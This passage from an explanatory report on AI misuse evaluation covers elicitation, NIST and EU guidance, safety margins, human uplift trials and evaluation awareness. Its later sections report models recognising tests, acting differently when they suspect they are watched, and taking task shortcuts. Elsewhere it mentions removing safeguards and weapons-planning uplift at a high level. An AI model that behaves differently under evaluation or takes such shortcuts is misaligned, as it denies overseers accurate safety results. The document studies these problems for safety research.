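| Skilled individual, agent, several attempts | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65 |
| Well-funded group, modified weights | 100% | 90% | 95% | 86 |

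The last factor is 100% in the first three rows because a person with a single answer has nothing to choose between, though they may still be unable to judge that answer. The student receives 95 answers, 57 of them wrong, and may not know which. The skilled individual sometimes picks the wrong attempt but can discard many bad answers before acting on them.

Suppose an evaluator has two weeks with a helpful-only version of the model and scores 78. That score is 43 points too high as an estimate for the low-skill misuser with an agent. It is also too high for a college choosing a study aid, whose students would solve only 38 of the tasks. But it is eight points too low for the well-funded group, which had longer to work and could fine-tune the weights.

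In a plain zero-shot chat with the safeguards on, where the user reveals their purpose, the model solves 20 tasks. That result is accurate for a low-skill misuser who stays in the chat window, but the same person would solve 35 after installing an agent. A developer who treated 20 as the general level of risk would misjudge the risk from every other misuser in the table.

The rows also show which safeguards would help. If the model refused every request that revealed a harmful purpose, the low-skill misuser's score could fall to zero, while the group with modified weights would still solve 86 tasks. Multiplying is a simplification, because real refusals aren't spread evenly across tasks. If the model mostly refuses tasks it would otherwise have solved, the low-skill misuser solves fewer than the formula predicts.

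### Do simple prompts represent unskilled users?

Evaluators often use a short zero-shot prompt to represent an unskilled user. The wording is realistic enough, since such a person won't collect solved examples or test fifty phrasings on practice tasks. Lack of prompting skill also matters less than it used to, because reasoning models work through a problem without being told to.

But the bare prompt also leaves out tools and a large token budget, and using these no longer takes much expertise. A ready-made agent can recover from errors that its user doesn't understand. Claude Code and Codex were not clearly worse than METR's own scaffolds, so someone who installs either one may have a scaffold about as good as a specialist evaluator's.

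Many unskilled people could also afford the tokens for a long run. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, and subscribers may not see the cost of a run at all. Users don't need knowledge to persist, either. When GPT-5 stopped to offer further help in METR's test, a real user could have typed "yes, go on".

An unskilled person still lacks the knowledge to choose a workable goal and to notice a mistake that looks plausible. How much this matters depends on the task. If a program either runs or crashes, the agent can check the result itself. Advice about a laboratory procedure can't be checked this way until someone tries it, which also takes materials and practical skill. The claim that simple prompts represent unskilled users is therefore mostly wrong for computing tasks, but closer to right for advice that a person must judge and carry out alone.

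In a fairer test of what an unskilled user could do, a non-expert would write a short opening message and any later replies. The test would run in a popular agent product with its default settings and safeguards. An expert playing the non-expert may give useful hints without noticing, which is one reason to run trials with real non-experts.

### The case for maximum elicitation

After a model's release, one capable person can work out a good scaffold or remove the safeguards from an open model, and thousands of others can copy the result if they know how to download it. An evaluator who tests the model only with a typical novice's current setup would miss this, since in six months novices may have the setup that experts use today. NIST advises developers to consider which ways of getting around their safeguards might become public.

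Tools also improve over time, even for users who make no special effort. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments show promise as forecasts, because a result that takes an evaluator great effort now may indicate what later models will do easily. This method is not yet established, but if it works, the highest score an evaluator can elicit gives officials some warning of later capabilities, while a score from a realistic setup describes only the present.

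Maximum elicitation also guards against the more expensive kind of error. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, L the harm if the developer takes no precautions and the ability exists, and C the cost of the precautions. If the precautions work, they are worth taking whenever

> p × L > C

If the harm would be 200 times the cost of precautions, they are worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%. A low score on a realistic chat test could hardly make a developer confident that the probability is below that, but failure after a serious attempt at maximum elicitation comes much closer.

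Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise a related objection to their own position. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats, and a small change in technology can make an impractical attack worthwhile. Broad tests of what models can do would then give early warning, even of abilities that no attacker wants yet. They reply that researchers have limited time and must still decide which threats to study and build defences against first.

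### The case for realism

Few people can do what a specialist evaluator does. An evaluator may have a version of the model without safeguards, engineers who repair failed runs, and the developer's help. A score obtained this way is a poor measure of what the millions of people without these advantages could do with the model. If developers assume that all misusers are equally capable, they can't tell which safeguard would stop which person, and may put a lot of resources into the wrong one.

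Phishing looked like a larger threat in tests than in crime figures. Studies had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sharp drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had held attackers back.

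The tests may even have measured the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, because only the most gullible people answer them. A model that writes flawless emails would not help these scammers. But crime figures are weak evidence that there is no threat, because criminals may adopt new tools slowly and the figures don't show whether AI-written messages deceived more of the people who received them.

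Safeguards that refuse detailed questions about computer security will also turn away students and the people who defend networks, which makes C larger than the simple formula suggests. Both p and L also depend on the user. An ability that only a few experts can bring out may do less harm than one available to anyone with a laptop, even if both produce the same maximum score. NIST therefore asks developers to consider how many people would misuse a model, what motivates them, and what tools they already have. It also warns that cheap early benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

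Much of the disagreement is about how quickly an expert's setup reaches other users. Setups for computing tasks seem to spread quickly, since agents have become ordinary products and anyone can copy a scaffold. For tasks that need hands-on skill or specialist judgement, copying an expert's prompts would give other users less of what they need to succeed. Testing the most a model can do is therefore a better guide to the near future in cybersecurity than in laboratory work. In both fields, that maximum alone is a poor guide to which safeguards to build.

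### What official guidance requires

NIST's draft on misuse recommends aiming for maximum performance in some tests and realism in others. To measure what a model can do, evaluators should use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to raise its performance as far as they can. If a misuser could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the result.

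NIST recommends testing the safeguards with a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker and tries to reach a set goal under realistic conditions. The developer compares the team's expertise, time and resources with the misuser's, and can make up for any shortfall by giving the team more access or dividing the task into easier parts. NIST also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the team fails in a chat window but succeeds with an agent while the safeguards are on, keeping the weights secret won't stop the misuser.

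The draft is voluntary, and it describes realistic imitation as hard. A company may lack the time or the rare expertise of the attackers it wants to imitate, and carrying out some attacks in full would be dangerous or unethical.

NIST's separate benchmark draft, AI 800-2, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. It covers language model tests in general, for companies that use models as well as those that build them. The guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes three design principles from this draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. *External validity* means that results under test conditions also hold in practice.

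Whether a test should look for the upper limit depends on its purpose. According to the international guidance, a test of a customer service product should resemble real customers' questions and conversations, while an evaluator looking for the upper limit may keep changing the prompts to reduce refusals. An average score suits the product test, and a worst-case score suits a risk assessment. In either case, evaluators should record whether the safeguards were on and why.

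The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to be realistic and to elicit the most a model can do. Developers can choose to follow the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

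Companies that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. At the least, they must elicit as much from the model as the misusers in each risk scenario could. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds in planned products and in known products built on similar models, so a developer planning to sell a coding agent can't rely on a chat test.

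Evaluators still need a strong test when the scenario involves novices, because matching the setup to the misuser is only a minimum and they also have a general duty to avoid underestimating the model. The Code leans towards eliciting the most a model can do, and it rules out setups less capable than the real product. Under the Code, evaluators should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to a helpful-only version if one exists. The Code sets out 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, whereas METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's first reasoning models.

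The Code leaves many details to the companies' own safety frameworks. Each framework must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. The company must review the framework at least once a year and consider how people are likely to use its models over the next 12 months. It should therefore take better agents and cheaper tokens into account even if the model stays the same.

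A developer can define a risk level in terms of one kind of user but test for it with another. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns meaningful help to novices, but the company tested gpt-oss by acting as an expert team that could retrain the model. This was reasonable for a model with public weights, since one expert could share a retrained version with many novices. The same test would reveal less about what novices could do with a model available only through an online service with safeguards.

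### How safety margins connect the two

NIST's guidance also includes a *safety margin*, like the one METR proposes, to allow for what an evaluation misses. NIST describes it as a buffer between the risk measured before release and the risk the model may actually pose. It can cover, for example, the extra time and knowledge that misusers have compared with a red team.

The Code requires companies that sign it to have a margin. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, evaluators failing to bring out the model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards. The company must describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for releasing the model. Neither document specifies how large the margin must be, so a developer could choose one too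 small to matter and still claim to have a margin.

Expressed in test scores, a simple rule would be to take precautions when

> measured score + margin ≥ dangerous score

Suppose the developer of the invented model considers a score of 85 dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group. The evaluator's highest score was 78. If the developer adds five points for methods the evaluator didn't try and four for improvements after release, the total is 87, and the developer takes precautions. Without this nine-point margin, the developer would have treated the model as safe, even though the group could reach 86.

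Suppose a low-skill misuser would be dangerous if they could solve 50 tasks. With an agent and working safeguards, this person solves 35, so adding a margin of ten tasks would still leave the total below 50. But if someone publishes an easy way to stop the model's refusals, the same person solves 70. The safeguards add more uncertainty than elicitation does, and a small margin cannot cover their failure. The developer needs to test this setup with the safeguards on and off, as NIST suggests for red-team exercises.

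Past errors are a better basis for setting a margin than a guess. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. A developer could compare its highest score for each earlier model at release with the best score anyone had obtained from that model a year later. If the later scores were 4, 9 and 12 points higher, a five-point margin would have been too small for two of the three models.

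## Trials with human users

In a trial with human users, some people do a task with a model, others do the same task without it, and researchers compare the results. This lets researchers directly observe how people behave with the model, which an evaluator would otherwise have to guess, even with a carefully matched setup.

### Random assignment and blind grading

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they have in mind and randomly divide them into two groups. One group gets a model as well as ordinary resources such as a search engine, while the control group gets only those resources. Both groups have the same task and the same amount of time.

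Random assignment spreads the more motivated participants across both groups. If people chose their own group, these participants might pick the one with the model and do better for reasons unrelated to it. In a large randomized trial, a clear difference in results probably comes from the model, because chance alone would rarely produce one.

Graders should be blinded, meaning they don't know which group produced the work, since a grader who expects the model to help may mark its users' work generously. Researchers can't blind the participants, who know whether they have a chatbot, so people in the control group may feel unfairly treated and make less effort.

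Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task with no person involved. Without that condition, a good result from people using the model might only mean that they copied its answers.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let H be the average score of people with ordinary resources, A the score of the model alone, and B the score of people with the model. Researchers report uplift in two ways:

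> uplift as a difference = B − H
>
> uplift as a ratio = B / H

The ratio of success rates and the difference between them can rank models differently. If one model raises a success rate from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If another raises the rate on a different task from 50% to 90%, the ratio is only 1.8, but the difference is 40 percentage points. Among 1,000 people who try each task, the first model adds 40 successes and the second adds 400.

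Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it can be compared across tasks scored on different scales. It has no finite value when H is zero, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new group of people capable of the task. In a small trial this warning can be false. If one in ten people could do the task unaided, there would still be a 12% chance that nobody in a control group of 20 would succeed, and a single success in the other group would then make the ratio infinite.

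Comparing how well people do a task using the model with how well the model does it alone shows how much of the model's ability reaches its users. If people using the model do worse than the model alone, some of its ability is not reaching them. They may also do better than both the model alone and people working without it.

Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK institute reserves the term for gains on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no people.

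### From written plans to a laboratory

In the first trials on biological risk, participants wrote plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a language model from 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count 15 teams and give a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in the plans' viability. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in 64% of such trials.

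OpenAI published its own trial the same year, in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*. The trial had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students, and compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone. The groups with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both trials used models that are now outdated, and neither could show whether anyone would succeed at the practical work.

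*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLM assistance affects novices' laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on five tasks with harmless materials. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelling how a laboratory makes a virus. The researchers described only the goals, so participants had to work out the methods.

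Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet with language models blocked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each person was in. After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for success on one task because the supplied materials had made the original standard too hard to meet. They did this before they knew which group would benefit.

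Four people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded intermediate steps.

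Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. A modest gain is therefore likely but unproven, and the interval includes the possibility that access lowers the chance of success.

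### What nine completions can establish

The main result depends on the nine participants who completed the sequence, four with models and five in the control group. Two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead, six to five. The observed ratio of the group with models to the control group is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given five completions in the control group, that interval corresponds to about one to 13 completions in the group with models.

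The group with models would have needed at least 13 completions to show a significant benefit under the trial's statistical test, so the models would have had to raise the success rate about 2.6-fold.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. They later calculated that, because so few participants finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

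More participants would help, but a trial would need about 350 people in each group, by the usual approximation, to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power. All of them would have to spend two months in a laboratory.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. A gain of that size would have meant about 25 completions in the group with models, but there were four. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that, under these conditions, mid-2025 models do not multiply a novice's chances of completion by five, though it provides very little evidence about whether they double them.

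Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning an *equivalence test* if a trial might be used to claim that a model is safe. Researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would consider harmless, and claim safety only if the whole range of plausible values for the uplift falls below it. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

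Guidance conflicts on how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for a new claim at a p-value of 0.005, to keep false findings out of policy. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the customary 0.05 and ask for at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the example above, the stricter threshold would raise the number of people needed per group from about 350 to about 600. For a safety test, Vaccaro and colleagues' position is more persuasive, since a developer can withdraw an unnecessary precaution later.

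Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue against formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies. After a small pilot, they concluded that researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes the way people work. The larger trial partly supports this, because its intermediate steps were more informative than its nine completions. But a description of a few volunteers cannot put an upper limit on uplift, and a developer needs that limit before calling a model safe.

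### Why the novices got stuck

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Their conversations show that they easily got step-by-step instructions for routine work. One task required exact technical details, which the models often got wrong. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but arrived at correct requests at about the same rate.

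Some of the knowledge may also be hard to put into text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Poor elicitation is another possible cause. All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, yet 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. However, people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for such a comparison. This comparison measured the amount of use rather than skill, so practised users might still have done better.

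### Novices on computer-based tasks

The gains are much larger when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology and general science questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, and others had only the internet.

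The headline figure, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without a model. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of roughly 12 points. On two of the virology tests, novices with models also scored higher than experts without models, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices up to 90.

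On most tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models. The table compares the two scores for each test where Zhang and colleagues report both.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

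The last two figures for models alone are averages over several models. The best model scored 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, below the novices. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions, but the evidence is weak. They used only 18 questions from that exam, with one participant for each, so five right answers would produce the novices' score. A few participants had also found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

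On the other tests, participants seem to have discarded correct answers. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models did better. When a model knows more than its user, a novice would often score higher on an exam by submitting the model's answer unchanged, but doing this outside an exam would leave them with no protection against the model's mistakes.

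One long task showed no benefit from models. Participants without them scored 58.2% and participants with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups a published paper explaining the central method, which probably removed most of the benefit a model could have provided.

The design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. Only ten people did the written tests, and they switched between working with and without models in a fixed pattern rather than by random assignment. The gains are too large and consistent for the design to explain them, but ten people is a small sample from which to generalize about novices.

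### The public and medical decisions

A trial of an everyday use found the largest gap between models and their users. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever its members normally would.

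| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group on either measure. On this evidence, a hospital that chose one of these models for its patients because of the 94.9% result would have no reason to expect any improvement.

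Information was lost at several points in the conversations. Many people left important symptoms out of their messages, whereas the models tested alone had received the full description. The models sometimes misunderstood a message or gave inconsistent advice. Often a model mentioned a relevant condition among several others, but the user's final answer left it out. A test of medical knowledge would miss all of these failures, because it supplies every relevant fact and grades the model's answer rather than the user's.

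This also helps explain why the biology novices got so much more from their models. They could paste a complete, expert-written question into the chat, while the medical participants had to decide what to tell the model.

The trial is limited because participants were acting out a case they had read about, whereas someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the description doesn't cover. The three models are also old. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms might close part of the gap, but it would take another trial to measure how much.

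### Developers' own trials

Companies run uplift trials before releasing models, usually with few participants. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 over extended periods and found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. The finding contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

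Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was much larger, with 527 participants who had some scientific education but no expertise. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants wrote plans for an imaginary attacker, and nobody carried out any part of them. One group used an unreleased model, a second used only a search engine, and a third used a search engine first and later revised its plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

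To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the company tested it again.

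Such a demanding rule produces few false alarms but can easily miss a real effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider the worse error. The comparison for revised plans may instead overstate uplift, because no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second session to work on them.

The trial also shows that the quality of a model's instructions is a poor measure of uplift. The experts rated the instruction as equal to an expert teacher's in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, but neither field met the standard for material uplift. The control group may have found enough information through a search engine, or the participants with the model may have failed to turn good instruction into a better plan.

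### How volunteers differ from misusers

Volunteers differ from misusers in ways that can raise or lower a result. A misuser may be more determined than a student paid by the hour, and may have years instead of eight weeks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for such tests, that incentives can dramatically affect performance. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus to participants who completed the protocol, but most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tests had no financial incentive to do well.

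Other conditions made the laboratory trial easier than real misuse. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which someone attempting misuse would have to obtain. The participants' models also ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because people with more skill or better tools could get more from the same models.

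Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues faced safeguards, and about 90% did not mention any difficulty getting past them. That figure is based on what participants happened to write about their experience, so it may miss people who had trouble but didn't say so. Exam questions also reveal less about a person's purpose than an open request for help with a weapon. The finding is a reason for concern about the safeguards of 2025, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to someone planning to cause harm.

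Keeping the control group away from AI is becoming harder. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now include AI-written answers, and that participants can use a chatbot at home after hours. AI use in the control group makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate is then 25%, so the measured gain is 15 percentage points instead of 20. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

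*Cyborg evals*, a forum post, quotes a February 2026 update from METR on its trials with software developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trials because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trials would understate its value. The post proposes comparing people who have the current generation of models with people who have the next. This avoids the problem but measures only what the new model adds, so several small gains could add up to a large uplift that no single trial had measured.

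Models also improve faster than researchers can finish a trial. In the laboratory study, newer models came out on days 28 and 35, and participants received them part-way through. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory test with models from this year. The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to older models. Models have become much more capable since then, which is a reason to expect more uplift now, but not to assume any particular amount.

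Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The interviewees' solutions include shared libraries of tasks and careful records of software versions. A team with a ready-made task and trained graders could start a new trial soon after a model's release, but novices would still need eight weeks in the laboratory.

### Can simulated users replace people?

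A trial would be far quicker if a second model simulated the user, because thousands of conversations could run overnight. The evaluator would give the second model a description of a patient or a novice, let it talk to the model under test, and score the outcome.

Bean and colleagues ran their medical cases with simulated patients. These named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the real participants. The simulation also did not predict where real people would go wrong.

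A model playing a patient probably leaves out fewer symptoms than a real patient, writes more clearly and is better at recognising the right diagnosis in a list. Telling the model to act like a layperson changes its tone more easily than it removes its knowledge. The simulation also won't include boredom or distrust of good advice unless researchers measure how often real people show them and build that in. Researchers need transcripts from a human trial to do this, and they would have to check the improved simulation against new participants.

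Real patients will probably do worse with a health product than simulated patients do, so a bad result in simulation is a useful warning, but a good result is not reassuring. In a misuse test, a simulated novice may likewise succeed where most real novices would fail. A conversation between two models also cannot test whether a person has the manual skill for laboratory work.

Human forecasts are also an unreliable substitute. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups, and the large benefit they expected from the models did not appear.

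Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, with weights fitted to the results of past trials:

> predicted uplift = b₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + b₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Developers would then run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This is a sensible way to ration expensive trials, but fitting the weights requires data from many comparable trials. The biology trials so far have measured exam answers, written plans and practical work, with different kinds of novices. In the laboratory trial, the models had excellent benchmark scores but their users gained little. A formula fitted to the exam results would have predicted a large uplift there.

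## Realistic test environments and models that recognise tests

A realistic test needs a realistic environment as well as a realistic user, whether a volunteer or a simulated patient. The environment includes the files the model can open, the responses its tools return, the earlier conversation and any internet access.

The user and the environment can be realistic or unrealistic independently. If a real shopkeeper asks a model for the shop's best month, but the only file is a tidy table of invented sales, only the user is realistic. The environment would be realistic if the model had a copy of the shop's actual computer, full of old drafts and duplicate files, even if a program sent the request instead of the shopkeeper.

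An artificial environment may be easier or harder than the real one. It may also let the model recognise that it is being tested. This is called *evaluation awareness*, and it can change what the model does.

### What gives a test away

Exam-style questions are an obvious clue that a model is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found other clues, including testing jargon, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal tone. Solved examples placed before a question are probably a clue too, since they are rare in ordinary chats.

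Some models judge whether a prompt is a test by its layout rather than its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) presented test prompts and real-use prompts in both a benchmark layout and a casual one. In the benchmark layout, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B correctly classified more than 90% of the test prompts but almost none of the real-use prompts.

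Agents have more clues that they are being tested. OpenAI discussed the problem in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company listed inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. More capable models notice such clues more easily, so an environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next.

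Realistic images may matter less. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models that control simulated robots. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

A model can recognise a test from the task itself or from flaws in the test environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. The institute took tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code and recreated them in its test environment, where it also ran tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage research. If a model recognises the recreated everyday tasks as tests, the problem is the environment. If it recognises only the sabotage tasks, more realistic files and tools will not help much, because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work.

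### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to search its reasoning for remarks about being in one, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the UK institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

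Evaluators can also ask the model directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each one to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test:

> P(eval) = answers of "test" / questions asked

An *AUROC* summarises each model's scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than that developer's older models.

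This measurement also needs elicitation. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, which could distort a comparison if the real transcripts come from different developers' models.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also reveals that a test is possible, so this method measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think of one unprompted.

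Evaluators with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognises a test without asking it. Nguyen and colleagues took the average difference between Llama 3.3-70B's activations in test and real-use contexts, and used it to build classifiers, called probes, for new prompts. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.83. The one they chose for further work classified 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging test as test-like, but only 37% in a set of short, more lifelike scenarios about deception. However, such probes can make the same mistake as Gemma and Llama. Nayan and colleagues cite evidence that probes often detect a prompt's layout rather than whether it is a test.

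### Effects on behaviour

Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. Infobae reports that the tests measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the tests, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

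The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 23%, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the cases in that comparison matched only approximately.

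A smaller experiment fits this explanation. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hints at the test's purpose. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

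Other results are harder to attribute to test recognition. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Either statement may simply make a model more cautious.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two groups may have contained different tasks, and *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

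Developers do not always report enough to correct for the effects of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's account of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, the company offers little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

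### Effects on capability scores

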